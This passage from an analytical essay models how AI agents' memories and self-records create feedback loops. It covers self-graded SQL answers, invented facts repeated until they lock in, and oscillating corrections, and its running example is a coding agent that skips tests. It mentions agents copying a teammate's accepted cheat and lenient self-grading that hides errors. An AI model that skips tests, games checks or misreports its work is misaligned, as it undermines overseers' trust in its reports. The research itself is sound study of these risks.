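Brown and colleagues show why with an example in which the next outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (current prediction). Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so the two ε terms add up and each round multiplies the gap by 2ε. With ε = 0.6, the gap grows by 20% every round, whereas it would shrink by 40% without the term for the last outcome.

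Memory doesn't always strengthen feedback in this way. Suppose the coding agent reads a running average in which the latest batch has a weight w and the old record has the rest:

record(next) = (1 − w) × record + w × (a + b × record)

The weights add up to 1, so any weight given to the old record is taken from new evidence. The fixed point is still a ÷ (1 − b), and the loop still converges for any b between 0 and 1, but each round now multiplies the gap by 1 − w(1 − b). With b = 0.5 and w = 0.1, this factor is 0.95. The record therefore falls from 60% to 44% in ten rounds, as slowly as it would for an agent with b = 0.95 that reads only its latest batch.

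A record that counts every job the agent has ever done converges even more slowly, because each new job has less weight than the one before. The gap shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power −(1 − b), where n is the number of jobs on record. Suppose an agent's first 40 jobs put its record at 60%, its fixed point is 20%, and the record updates after every job. After 4,000 jobs, the average record would be about 24% if b is 0.5 and still about 52% if b is 0.95. Both records converge eventually, but removing nine tenths of the gap in the second case would take 10²⁰ times as many jobs as the agent started with.

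Unlike Brown and colleagues, Farina and Perdomo assume nothing about how the data respond to the deployed model, so the data may jump at a cut-off or depend on every model deployed so far. They assume instead that the learner uses a no-regret method. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single model that, in hindsight, would have done best on the same data. A method is no-regret if its average regret falls towards zero whatever data arrive. Several standard training methods have this property for suitable losses.

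A random mixture of the models such a method produces is provably approximately stable, since no single model would have done much better on the data the mixture generated. When the data depend on the full history, the same holds for the sequence of models. This is a weaker kind of settling, because the individual models may keep changing. The result still requires a learner that reduces a loss.

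### Does the theory apply to an agent reading its notes?

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write conclusions into a store and later retrieve them. They argue of performative prediction theory that "none of that machinery applies" to such a loop. Performative prediction concerns a loop that runs through an outside world that reacts to the model, whereas their agent's loop runs inside one process, so its course depends on how the model reads its own records. They keep the theory's idea of analysing the loop's fixed point instead of the quality of each prediction.

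A stronger reason for doubt than the missing outside world is that an agent reading its notes doesn't minimise a loss. Retraining searches for the parameters with the lowest loss, whereas the agent continues a text with fixed weights. Strong convexity and smoothness are properties of a loss, so they don't describe this step, and ρ can't be calculated from them. The no-regret theorem doesn't apply for the same reason.

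Some of the theory still applies to the simplest kind of record. Suppose a script counts the skipped tests in each batch and writes the exact percentage into the summary. That percentage is the number with the lowest squared error on the batch, so the script is doing repeated retraining with a single number as its model. The agent takes the place of the outside world, because it reads the number and changes its behaviour in response. The distribution map is the agent's response to each recorded rate, and ρ is the largest magnitude of b at any rate. If ρ is below 1 and the batches are large, the theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point and convergence to it from any starting rate.

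This match no longer holds when a language model writes the summary. A phrase such as "Tends to skip tests" is not the best fit to any data, and a lenient grader would give a rate that is consistently too low. The theorem also requires b to be small at every recorded rate. An agent whose skip rate jumps from 5% to 25% when the recorded rate passes 15% fails this condition at 15%, even though its average b is 0.2.

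The idea of contraction does carry over, because it doesn't depend on a loss. The last step of the proof uses Banach's fixed-point theorem, which covers any rule for turning one state into the next, provided that the rule shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed proportion. In principle, the state could be an agent's whole memory. To use the theorem, someone would have to define a distance between memories and show that a round of acting, logging and summarising shrinks it in this way. Without that evidence, we can't assume that an agent meets the theorem's condition.

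The result that a fixed point exists is even easier to apply to an agent's record. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 1950s argument by the economist Herbert Simon and others about whether a published election forecast could come true despite its influence on voters. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast that causes it, with both running from 0 to 1, a continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. With the recorded rate in place of the forecast, the same argument proves that any agent whose behaviour responds continuously to its record has at least one fixed point. It doesn't prove that the agent will reach one. When b = 1.2, for example, there is a fixed point at 20%, but the agent moves away from it.

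All of these results also assume that the response stays the same. The coding agent's response to a recorded rate of 30% may change when the company updates the model, when the jobs change, or when another note enters the context. Brown and colleagues call their own guarantees conditional because an institution has no clear way to verify how the world responds to it. The theory fits more directly when developers retrain the weights on usage data, as Cursor does with its coding model. But the loss of a large neural network isn't shaped like a single bowl, so the 2020 theorem doesn't strictly cover that case either.

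### A loop can settle at a bad rate

Whether the loop settles depends on b, and the level at which it settles depends on both a and b. With b = 0.5, an agent with a = 0.1 settles at 20%, and an agent with a = 0.4 settles at 80% just as quickly. In both cases, the feedback doubles a, the rate the agent would have after a clean record. With b = 0.95, it multiplies a by 20.

At the fixed point, the record is also accurate. The second agent reads that it skips the tests in 80% of jobs, and it goes on to skip them in 80% of jobs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. An auditor who checked only whether the agent's summaries matched its logs would find nothing wrong.

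Perdomo (2025) proved an extreme version of this result in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He showed that a forecaster can always find predictions that match the outcomes they cause, however people respond, but that in some cases these predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest loss of all the alternatives. For example, a coin might always land heads if the forecast probability of heads is above 50%, always land tails if it is below 50%, and be fair if it is exactly 50%. A forecast of 50% is then accurate about the probability but doesn't help predict any toss, while a forecast of 100% would always be right.

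Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to the sensitivity, so the two are close when feedback is weak and coincide when there is none. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic argue in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal when feedback is strong, and that developers should then directly minimise the loss after deployment.

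For an agent's record, that would help only with the right loss. Squared error measures how well a record predicts the agent's behaviour, and extreme behaviour is the easiest to predict. For the agent with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the record with the lowest squared error is a false one of 100%, which pushes the actual rate up from 80% to 90%. If the loss instead counts skipped tests, the best record is 0%, which is also false but brings the actual rate down to 40%.

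## Do agents' records settle at one level, or do early errors become permanent?

Both happen. In an agent that wrote database queries, the share of trusted records that were wrong rose to about 42% and then levelled off. Agents that answered one question about an invented company 150 times usually ended with a memory that was either mostly right or almost entirely wrong. Which one happens seems to depend mainly on how closely the agent follows its records.

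In the loops below, the number carried from one round to the next is the share of stored records that are wrong, instead of a rate of skipped tests.

### An agent that grades its own answers

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, tested an agent that answers questions by writing queries in SQL, a language for searching databases. For each of the 1,534 questions in a public test called BIRD, the agent read its records of the four most similar past questions, wrote a query, and judged whether the query was right. The software stored the question, query and verdict, and never deleted a record. The agent sees its old verdicts when it reads these records, so it may trust a wrong query it once marked correct.

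Call a record trusted if the agent marked it correct, and let p be the share of trusted records that are wrong. The model of the loop uses four numbers, all measured on this agent:

- **Base error rate (e₀ = 0.32):** how often the agent is wrong when the records it retrieves include no trusted errors.
- **Memory-to-behaviour coupling (κ = 0.38):** how much the error rate rises as the share of trusted errors goes from none to all.
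- **Self-grade leniency (ℓ = 0.76):** the probability that the agent marks its own wrong answer as correct.
- **Sensitivity (s = 0.90):** the probability that it marks its own right answer as correct.

The error rate is e = e₀ + κp, up to a maximum of 1. A new answer becomes a trusted record only if the agent marks it correct, which happens to a share eℓ of all answers that are wrong and a share (1 − e)s that are right. The share of new trusted records that are wrong is therefore

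q = eℓ ÷ (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

With a clean memory, the error rate e is 0.32. Wrong answers that pass the grader make up 0.32 × 0.76 = 0.243 of all answers, and right answers that pass make up 0.68 × 0.90 = 0.612, so q, the share of passing answers that are wrong, is 0.284. If the agent then reads a memory with that share of errors, e rises to 0.428 and q to 0.387. The table continues the calculation and adds the case of a memory that starts out entirely wrong.

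| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.4% | 38.7% | 42.5% | 44.0% | 45% |
| 100% | 66.3% | 53.0% | 47.9% | 46.0% | 45% |

Here b is between about 0.36 and 0.40 at every value of p, so the loop is a contraction and settles at the same fixed point wherever it starts. The table assumes that each round's records replace those from the previous round. If the memory keeps every record, the loop approaches the same point more slowly. With b near 0.38, the remaining gap shrinks to about a quarter of its size each time the number of records grows tenfold.

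### How well does the prediction fit?

In the actual memory, 42% of trusted records were wrong, close to the predicted 45% and well above the 28% predicted if errors in memory never cause new ones. Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that feedback multiplied the corruption by about 1.6.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks. With the agent's actual overall error rate of 46% and the same leniency and sensitivity, the formula for q gives 42% whether or not there is any feedback. The match therefore tests only the model's prediction of the overall error rate, which was 49%, and the researchers had estimated e₀ and κ from the errors in the same run.

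The 28% baseline is doubtful too. It is based on an assumed error rate of 32% without feedback, but an otherwise identical agent with no memory got 48% of questions wrong. At that rate, and with the same grading, 43% of the agent's trusted records would be wrong without feedback. The 32% rate may be lower because good records helped the agent a lot, or because questions whose neighbours in memory are all correct tend to be easy.

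The researchers checked the second possibility by measuring κ separately for simple, moderate and challenging questions. κ stayed between 0.32 and 0.40, so these broad differences in difficulty don't explain it, though finer ones might. Wrong records probably do some harm, because accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points when the researchers marked suspect records as untrusted. It is still unclear how much of the 42% comes from the loop.

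### Leniency differs between models

The same researchers measured leniency on factual questions by having each model answer and then judge its own answer without seeing the correct one. The last column of the table is calculated from each model's leniency and the other three values, which come from the SQL agent.

| Grader | Leniency | Plausible range | Trusted records wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
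| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 26–35% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 36–47% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 49–58% | 32% |
| The SQL agent | 76% | not given | 45% |

If the grader accepted every answer, right or wrong, the long-run share would be 52%. The SQL agent's own grading therefore does little to reduce the errors in its memory. The calculation treats leniency as a fixed trait of each model, but it probably also depends on the task, since a plausible wrong query may be harder to spot than a wrong fact.

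The three models' figures are not a ranking, because the researchers did not check all the answers against the truth in the same way. Haiku's figure is also uncertain. In a set of 300 of its answers used elsewhere in the paper, Haiku marked 144 as correct, but only 15 of those were, which implies a leniency of at least 45%.

### Could every trusted record become wrong?

Asadolahi and colleagues also claim that if the coupling is strong enough, errors accumulate until every trusted record is wrong. Their proof assumes that an agent reading an entirely wrong memory makes an error every time. Under their formula, that is true only if e₀ + κ is at least 1.

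The measured values of e₀ and κ add up to 0.70, so even with a fully wrong memory, the agent would answer 30% of questions correctly, and right answers would make up about a third of the new trusted records. When everything the agent retrieved was a trusted error, its actual error rate was 61%, below the predicted 70%. As long as e₀ + κ is below 1, the formula has exactly one fixed point, and the loop approaches it from any starting point.

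Beyond that limit, the share of wrong records an agent ends up with can depend on the share it starts with. Suppose an agent has a base error rate of 0.10, a coupling of 0.95, a leniency of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.9. If less than 86% of its trusted records are wrong at the start, the share settles near 15%. If more than 86% are wrong, it rises to 100%. Both outcomes are possible because the agent makes few mistakes of its own but copies nearly all the ones it reads.

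### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a model of how early luck can have lasting effects. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is two in three.

Early draws matter more because the urn holds fewer balls. The first draw changes the share of red balls by 17 percentage points, while the hundredth changes it by less than one. The share always settles, but the level differs from run to run, and before the first draw every level between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If nine of the twelve balls are red after ten draws, the final share will typically be within about 12 points of 75%. If the share is still about 75% after a hundred draws, the final share will typically be within 4 points of that level.

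In the urn, the chance of adding a red ball equals the recorded share of red balls, so b is exactly 1. Every share is a fixed point, and nothing pulls the urn back from the share it happens to reach. In a loop with b = 0.95, by contrast, the effect of the starting record eventually fades, though slowly.

The best-known application is to policing, which Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled with urns in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In the model, software sends officers more often to districts with more recorded crime, and the officers record only the crime they find there. Chen and colleagues cite the paper as an example of a loop that runs through the outside world.

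If two districts have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols depends on early chance, as in the simple urn. If one district has slightly more crime, each patrol there adds slightly more to the record, and eventually nearly all patrols go to that district. The recorded totals then greatly exaggerate the difference in crime between the districts, even though every entry may be true.

### One question, asked 150 times

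An agent may repeat a false claim more often or less often than the claim appears in its memory. Chen and colleagues measured how often an agent repeats false claims, using an append-only store, where the software adds records but never removes any.

Each run concerned an invented company and an invented figure, such as 68.91 million, with a false version that differed by one digit. The store began with ten records, nine of them false in the main experiment. At each step the software drew eight records at random, the model answered a plain question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store. The prompt did not warn the model that records might be wrong. After 150 steps the store held 160 records, including the original true one, so the false share could not exceed 99.4%.

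The copy function, γ, gives the probability that the agent makes a false claim, given the share of false records among the eight it reads. The table shows part of this function for five open models, measured over 44 topics. The last two columns compare how often the store ended mostly false with the actual model and in a simulation that replaced the model with its copy function.

| Model | 4 of 8 false | 6 of 8 false | 7 of 8 false | Ended mostly false | Simulated |
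|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 10% | 93% | 68% | 61% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 59% | 86% | 70% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 52% | 91% | 73% | 81% |
| Ministral 8B | 21% | 71% | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

When all eight records were false, every model repeated the false claim every time. Gemma usually gave the true figure if at least two of the eight records supported it, but rarely if only one did, so its copy function is almost a step function.

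The simulation uses the same runs that supplied the copy function, which makes it easier to match the results. In a stricter test, the researchers measured the function on half of the topics and used it to predict the results for the other half. The predictions were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average.

### The drift equation

Let f be the share of false records in a store of n records. On average, each new answer changes f by about

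(γₑ(f) − f) ÷ n

where γₑ(f) is the copy probability averaged over the random draws of eight records. If the agent makes the false claim more often than the claim appears in the store, f rises. If it makes the claim less often, f falls. If γₑ(f) equals f at every share, the store behaves like a Pólya urn.

For example, any eight of the ten starting records include either seven false ones, with a probability of 80%, or eight, with a probability of 20%. Gemma's first answer is therefore false with a probability of about 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1, or 94%. This is above the 90% in the store, so f rises slightly on average.

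Division by n means that each answer matters less as the store grows. The chance of retrieving a single true record also falls, from 80% when the store holds ten records to 20% when it holds 40 and 5% when it holds 160. An early true answer adds a second true record while the software still has a good chance of retrieving both.

### Two outcomes

Of 220 runs that started with 90% of the store false, 173 ended with more than half of it false and 39 with less than a third false. Only 8 ended in between, about a sixth of the number expected if the results had been spread evenly. The false share averaged 95% in the first group and 16% in the second. Across all runs it averaged 79%, but only 18 runs ended within 10 percentage points of that average.

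Two of Gemma's runs ended very differently, although seven of the first eight records it read in each were false. In one, Gemma answered with the true figure and went on to give it 148 times out of 150. In the other, it answered with the false figure and went on to give it 146 times.

In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps correctly predicted the outcome. Predictions made at step 30 were no more accurate. Fifteen runs are too few to say exactly how early the outcome becomes clear.

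Even runs that began mostly true often ended mostly false. Gemma's store ended mostly false in 50% of runs that began 10% false, 70% of those that began 30% false, and 75% of those that began half false. None of these 60 runs finished in the gap between the two groups. Planting three different false figures instead of one made little difference, because whichever figure the agent copied first soon outnumbered the others.

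Models could sometimes still give the true answer when most of the records in a store were false. In a separate test with stores that were 90% false, four models gave the true answer 12% to 23% of the time. When the researchers asked each question eight times, drawing records again each time, the true answer came up at least once for 62% to 75% of the questions.

### Explanations that failed

Chen and colleagues withdrew several of their own explanations for these results. One was that the outcome shows early because each new record changes the share less than the one before. This effect is real but too weak to settle the outcome within two steps, since a store could in principle still reach either extreme from any share until about step 49.

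Another explanation was that each answer is an independent random draw. If so, runs with larger starting stores should end closer together, because each answer makes less difference. Making the starting store eight times larger should have cut the spread of outcomes by a factor of 2.83, but it cut the spread by a factor of only 1.07. Successive answers within a run are therefore linked, and the link doesn't weaken as the store grows.

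They also reported at first that models which copied more false claims in the opening steps more often ended up with mostly false records. The correlation was between 0.92 and 0.98 across five models with three topics each. With 44 topics, it fell to between 0.31 and 0.80 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Differences between topics could explain much of this. Each of the 44 random seeds selected a different invented company and false figure. The seed explained 58% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 6% for the choice of model. On some topics, a model may favour one of the two figures, perhaps because of the figure's digits or the order of the records. Its first answer would then reflect that preference, which a larger starting store would not weaken.

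The copy function also seems to depend on more than the number of false records. In runs that started 90% false, Gemma repeated a lone false record among eight only 3% of the time. At that rate, a store that started 10% false should nearly always lose its false records, but half of Gemma's 20 runs that started 10% false ended mostly false.

Whether the result counts as lock-in depends on whether chance or the topic decides the outcome. If the topic decides it, two identical agents given the same question would usually end up with the same answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running each topic many times with different random draws.

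### Real facts and stronger models

A model asked about an invented company can rely only on its records. When the researchers instead asked about 36 real capital cities, with another real capital planted as the false answer, most stores of records corrected themselves. Across two small models, only 17% of the 360 runs that started with 90% false records ended mostly false, compared with 5% of runs that started with 10% false records.

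Prior knowledge made the models less likely to copy records. When every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the false capital 71% of the time for the third of facts they knew least well and 41% for the third they knew best. A store full of false records would therefore keep receiving some true ones.

Chen and colleagues instead emphasise that a simple threshold predicted whether the share of false records would rise or fall in 353 of the 360 runs that started with 10% false records. When the false share, f, is small, the chance that a draw of eight records includes a false one is about 8f. The false share therefore grows if the agent repeats a lone false record more than one time in eight. But they measured how often the agent did this in the same runs whose direction they predicted. The false share also fell in most runs, so always predicting a fall could have been right in as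 many as 341 of them.

Greater ability did not help with invented facts. When the store started 90% false, it ended mostly false in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. The researchers had expected this in fewer than half of the runs. Both models are well behind today's best, but a better model would not necessarily do better, because ability alone can't supply missing information, and siding with nine records out of ten is reasonable when there is no other evidence. The test doesn't show that strong models would keep repeating errors they could check.

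### The retrieval rule can change the outcome

The experiments above drew records at random, but most real systems rank them by similarity to the question. Switching from random retrieval to this kind of ranking lowered the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53% to 3% when the store started 10% false, and raised it from 93% to 100% when the store started 90% false. These figures come from only two models with ten topics each.

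The likely reason is that ranking nearly stops the loop. In one check, the software retrieved the same eight records at each of 59 consecutive steps. The agent kept adding answers that it never read again, so its behaviour depended on the records that happened to rank highest at the start. Early records still had a permanent effect, but the agent's later answers did not reinforce it.

Chen and colleagues' tests supported neither of two explanations they had proposed for why ranking mattered, first that it returned fewer distinct answers and then that the number of false records varied less between steps. When they varied how many of the eight places they filled by ranking, and filled the rest at random, 45% of runs ended mostly false with no ranked places, 15% with four, 20% with six and none with eight. They had predicted a steady decline, and the result with six broke it by only a single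 run.

Better search would not have picked out the true records. The question contained the company's name but not the figure, so two records that differed by one digit matched it almost equally well. None of the three ranking methods the researchers examined could usefully distinguish them.

### Memories that overwrite old records

Many memory systems replace old records instead of keeping them all. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each task four slots, two for successes and two for failures. New experience updates or replaces the contents of a slot rather than adding another.

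In this system, a record counts as wrong if it gets credit without helping the agent. This can happen because all the retrieved records share the credit when a task succeeds, so a useless record can get credit when it is retrieved alongside a useful one.

If a good slot turns wrong with probability c in each round, and a wrong one recovers with probability r, each slot behaves like the two-state chain of refusals, and the long-run share of wrong slots is c ÷ (c + r). The paper proves a slightly more general result, that if c never exceeds an upper limit and r never falls below a lower limit above zero, the long-run share is at most c ÷ (c + r) calculated from those two limits.

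For example, if c is 5% and r is 20%, the long-run share of wrong slots is 20%, an average of 0.8 out of four. The gap between the current share and the long-run share shrinks by a quarter each round, so a memory that starts entirely wrong is 80% wrong after one round and about 25% wrong after ten.

The bound is weak if errors make further errors much more likely. Suppose c can rise to 60% and r can fall to 5% when most slots are wrong. The bound then guarantees only that no more than 92% of slots will be wrong on average. The memory would eventually recover, but it could stay mostly wrong for a long time.

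*Darwinian Memory* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps r above zero in practice. Its agent operates phone apps and stores sequences of actions that it can replay. Occasionally the agent ignores a stored sequence and tries the task afresh. If the new attempt succeeds in fewer steps, the new sequence replaces the old one. The system also deletes sequences that have failed checks or that the agent rarely uses.

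Overwriting can remove the last correct record as well as a wrong one. An append-only store keeps its true records, although the agent may almost never retrieve them. Overwriting also doesn't prevent lock-in if wrong records have no chance of being corrected. The coding agent with b = 1.2 goes to 0% or 100% even though each summary replaces the last one.

### Why the results differ

| Task | Records removed | Retrieval | Wrong answers when all retrieved records are wrong | Outcome |
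|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | None | Most similar questions | 61% | Levels off at about 42% wrong |
| Invented facts | None | Random | 100% | Two separate groups |
| Real capitals | None | Random | 41–71% | Mostly cleans itself |

Both agents have append-only memory, so keeping every record can't by itself explain the two outcomes. The outcome depends more on how an agent's error rate changes with the share of false records. An agent asked about an invented company makes no false claims when all its records are true and only false claims when all of them are false, so either extreme sustains itself. The SQL agent makes some mistakes even with clean records and solves some questions even with wrong ones, so neither extreme can last.

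The steepness of the response between the extremes also matters. The SQL agent's slope b never exceeds about 0.4. Gemma's copy function jumps from 10% to 93% when seven of eight records are false rather than six. Random retrieval smooths out this jump, but b still reaches nearly 3 when about 86% of the store is false.

The tests also differ in how agents reuse their records. In the invented-fact test, every answer becomes evidence about the question the agent will face next. In the SQL test, a wrong query affects other questions only if they are similar, and the agent still has the database to work from. A memory of many different tasks may therefore contain small clusters of repeated errors even when its overall error rate is steady.

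### From facts to conduct

These memories hold facts and solutions to tasks, so applying the results to a record of an agent's conduct is an inference. An agent can copy a false figure word for word, but a note that it skipped its tests describes an action it can repeat, avoid or ignore.

In the earlier experiments on conduct, small models playing a character shifted their choices only slightly after reading about a past deed, which should make the loop settle at one level. But agents in the reward-hacking experiment copied a teammate's accepted cheat every time. A response that strong could let the loop settle at either of two levels, especially if agents rarely cheat without such an example.

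A lenient grader can also have the opposite effect on a record of conduct. Suppose the coding agent skips its tests in 10% of jobs after a clean record, and b is 0.5. With perfect grading, its skip rate settles at 20%. If the grader catches only 60% of the skips, the record reinforces the habit less, and the skip rate settles at about 14%, while the agent's summary shows about 9%.

That calculation applies to a summary that only counts bad behaviour. If the memory also stores each undetected skip as an example of a successful job, the agent may copy it, as the SQL agent copies wrong queries that it marked as correct. Lenient grading would then strengthen the habit of skipping.

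## Can the loop swing back and forth?

The loop can swing back and forth in theory, if the agent overcorrects or corrects itself using an old record. Language models that keep rewriting their own text do alternate between two versions, and agents sometimes repeat the same sequence of steps on a task. But no published experiment seems to have had an agent read its own rate of misbehaviour over many rounds, so it is unknown whether an agent's conduct oscillates in this way.

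### Overcorrection

When b is negative, the coding agent skips its tests less often after reading a high skip rate and more often after reading a low one. The affine model, x(next) = a + b·x, covers this case too. Suppose a is 0.3, b is −0.5 and the first record shows 60%. The next rate is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0%. The agent then reads 0%, and its rate rises to 30%.

As with positive feedback, each round multiplies the gap between the rate and the fixed point by b. When b is negative, the gap also changes sign each round, so the rate alternates between above and below the fixed point. These swings shrink if b is between −1 and 0 and grow if b is below −1.

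| a | b | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 60% | 0% | 30% | 15% | 22.5% | 20% |
| 0.44 | −1.2 | 60% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 44% | 0% and 44% in turn |
| 0.44 | −1.2 | 21% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 18.3% | 22.1% | 0% and 44% in turn |

All three rows have a fixed point at 20%. In the last row, the swings grow by a fifth each round until the formula gives a negative rate. A real rate can't go below 0%, so the agent ends up alternating between 0% and 44%. Its average is then 22%, and someone who saw only yearly totals would think its behaviour was steady.

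If b is below −1, a recorded rate 10 points higher lowers the next rate by more than 10 points. The experiments on bad histories found only weak hints of compensation, far weaker than this would require.

A summary in words could still cause oscillation. Suppose the summariser writes "Usually runs tests" when the skip rate is below 15% and "Tends to skip tests" otherwise. If the agent skips 30% of tests after the first phrase and 5% after the second, it will alternate between 5% and 30% forever. This loop has no fixed point, because at 15% the agent's skip rate jumps from above the recorded rate to below it. Testing only records of 0% and 100% would again miss the jump and give a b of −0.25.

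### Stale summaries

In the affine model, the agent sets its rate afresh each round. Another agent might keep a standing rule in its notes about how often to run the tests, and revise that rule after each summary. If T is the target rate, r the recorded rate and k the strength of the correction, then

x(next) = x + k(T − r)

When the record is fresh, r equals x. If e is the gap x − T, the equation becomes e(next) = (1 − k)e. The gap shrinks when 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable when k is between 0 and 2.

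If the record is one round old, the agent corrects the gap it had a round earlier:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k eₜ₋₁

To solve this, we can try eₜ = zᵗ, where z is the number that multiplies the gap each round. Substituting and dividing by zᵗ⁻¹ gives z² − z + k = 0. Its two solutions add up to 1 and multiply to k, and the gap dies away only if both are smaller than 1 in size. For k between 0 and ¼, both are real numbers between 0 and 1. Above ¼, they are complex numbers of size √k, so the gap swings back and forth, and the swings change in size by a factor of √k each round. The loop is therefore stable only for k between 0 and 1.

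The table shows the skip rate for a target of 20%, starting from 30%. In the rows with an old record, the rate was also 30% in the round before.

| Record | k | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1.5 | 15% | 22.5% | 18.8% | 20.6% | 19.7% | 20.2% |
| One round old | 0.5 | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 20% |
| One round old | 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
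| One round old | 1.5 | 15% | 0% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 56.3% | 30% |

With a correction of k = 1.5, the loop settles if the record is fresh and swings widely if it is old. At k = 1, the old record produces a cycle that repeats every six rounds.

*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) derives the limit on k for any delay, using a model of agents whose false claims a verifier corrects late. If the record is δ rounds old, k must be below 2 sin(π ÷ (4δ + 2)). The limit is 2 for a fresh record, 1 after one round, 0.62 after two and 0.28 after five. At the limit, a full swing takes 4δ + 2 rounds, so older records cause slower swings.

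A developer's target for false test reports would be 0%, and the rate can't go below that. Itkin shows that the rate then simply falls to zero unless something keeps pushing it up. If pressure to finish quickly adds g to the rate each round, the rate balances at g ÷ k instead of zero and can swing around that level. With k = 1, g = 10 percentage points and a record one round old, the rate can run 0%, 0%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 10% and then repeat.

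Delay doesn't narrow the stable range for an agent that sets its rate from scratch each round. If such an agent reads a record one round old, the odd and even rounds form two separate loops. Each loop still settles when b is between −1 and 1, but takes twice as long.

### Averaging several rounds

Suppose the agent in the affine model reads the average of its last two rates. The gap then follows

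eₜ₊₁ = (b ÷ 2)(eₜ + eₜ₋₁)

and the same substitution gives z² − (b ÷ 2)z − b ÷ 2 = 0. For negative b down to −8, the solutions are complex numbers of size √(−b ÷ 2), which is below 1 if b is above −2. For positive b they are ordinary numbers, and the larger one reaches 1 when b is 1. Averaging therefore widens the stable range of b from (−1, 1) to (−2, 1). It helps only on the negative side because alternating highs and lows cancel out in the average, whereas a steady climb does not.

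With b = −1.2 and two initial rates of 60%, the agent that used to alternate now has rates of 0%, 8%, 39%, 16%, 11% and 28%, and eventually settles at 20%. With a running average, the loop can settle even when overcorrection is stronger. If the latest batch has weight w, the loop settles when b is between 1 − 2 ÷ w and 1. For a weight of one half, that means b between −3 and 1.

But averaging doesn't help an agent that revises a standing rule. Averaging two rounds leaves the agent's stable range of k unchanged at 0 to 2, and averaging three narrows the range to 0 to 1.5, because the average includes older information.

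### Agents that follow a delayed correction

Itkin also tested delay on groups of three language-model agents, which estimated eight quantities with known values. Software measured the error in either each agent's latest estimate or its estimate from five rounds earlier, then calculated a suggested new estimate that corrected half of that error (k = 0.5). Itkin prompted the agents to follow this suggestion and their peers' estimates. With the five-round delay, k was well above the limit of 0.28.

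A run overshot if the group's average estimate was clearly too high at one point and clearly too low at another. With the old estimates, this happened in 96% to 100% of the 24 runs for each of five models, and in 58% for the sixth. With fresh estimates, it happened in no more than 4% of runs for any model. But the software imposed the correction rule, so the agents only had to pass the swing along. The runs were also too short to show whether the swing would last.

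In a second experiment, on 400 factual questions, a language model did the checking, using either the latest answers or those from five rounds earlier. The share of wrong answers fluctuated about equally in both conditions. This gives no sign that delay causes oscillation when a model does the checking, but the comparison is inconclusive because agents often declined to answer.

### Repeated correction of one answer

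A model that reconsiders the same answer several times is in a similar loop. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show each model its last answer and ask the question again. Let CL be the probability that a right answer stays right, and CS the probability that a wrong one becomes right. The accuracy after each round is then

accuracy(next) = CS + (CL − CS) × accuracy

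This is the affine model with b = CL − CS. Accuracy would swing back and forth only if b were negative, which would mean that models fixed wrong answers more often than they kept right ones. In tests of eight models over five rounds, b was between 0 and 1, and accuracy approached a limit from one side. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy generally levels off after one or two rounds.

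The average can stay steady while individual answers flip back and forth. Easy questions also raise CL and hard ones lower CS, so b could be positive when pooled across questions even if it were negative on some of them.

In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) counted a task as oscillating if one correction changed the answer and the next changed it back. With at most three corrections, this happened in 14.5% of 440 reasoning tasks when GPT-4 was simply asked to reconsider, and in 9.8% with Reflexion. Their own method, which diagnoses the type of error and can restore an earlier answer, reduced the figure to 3.6%. But a model that picked at random between two answers every time would meet this definition in 37.5% of tasks with three corrections. Some of the reversals may therefore be due to chance rather than a reaction to the previous answer.

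*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models become less uncertain as they repeatedly revise their answers. That fits a loop that settles but doesn't rule out a cycle, because models can become more confident while alternating between answers.

### Paraphrases that alternate

The clearest cycles come from repeated paraphrasing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The versions soon fell into two groups, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds. GPT-4o-mini, for example, alternated between sentences that began "In this way" and "In this manner".

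The researchers measured this with a score they call the 2-periodicity degree:

τ = 1 − the average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

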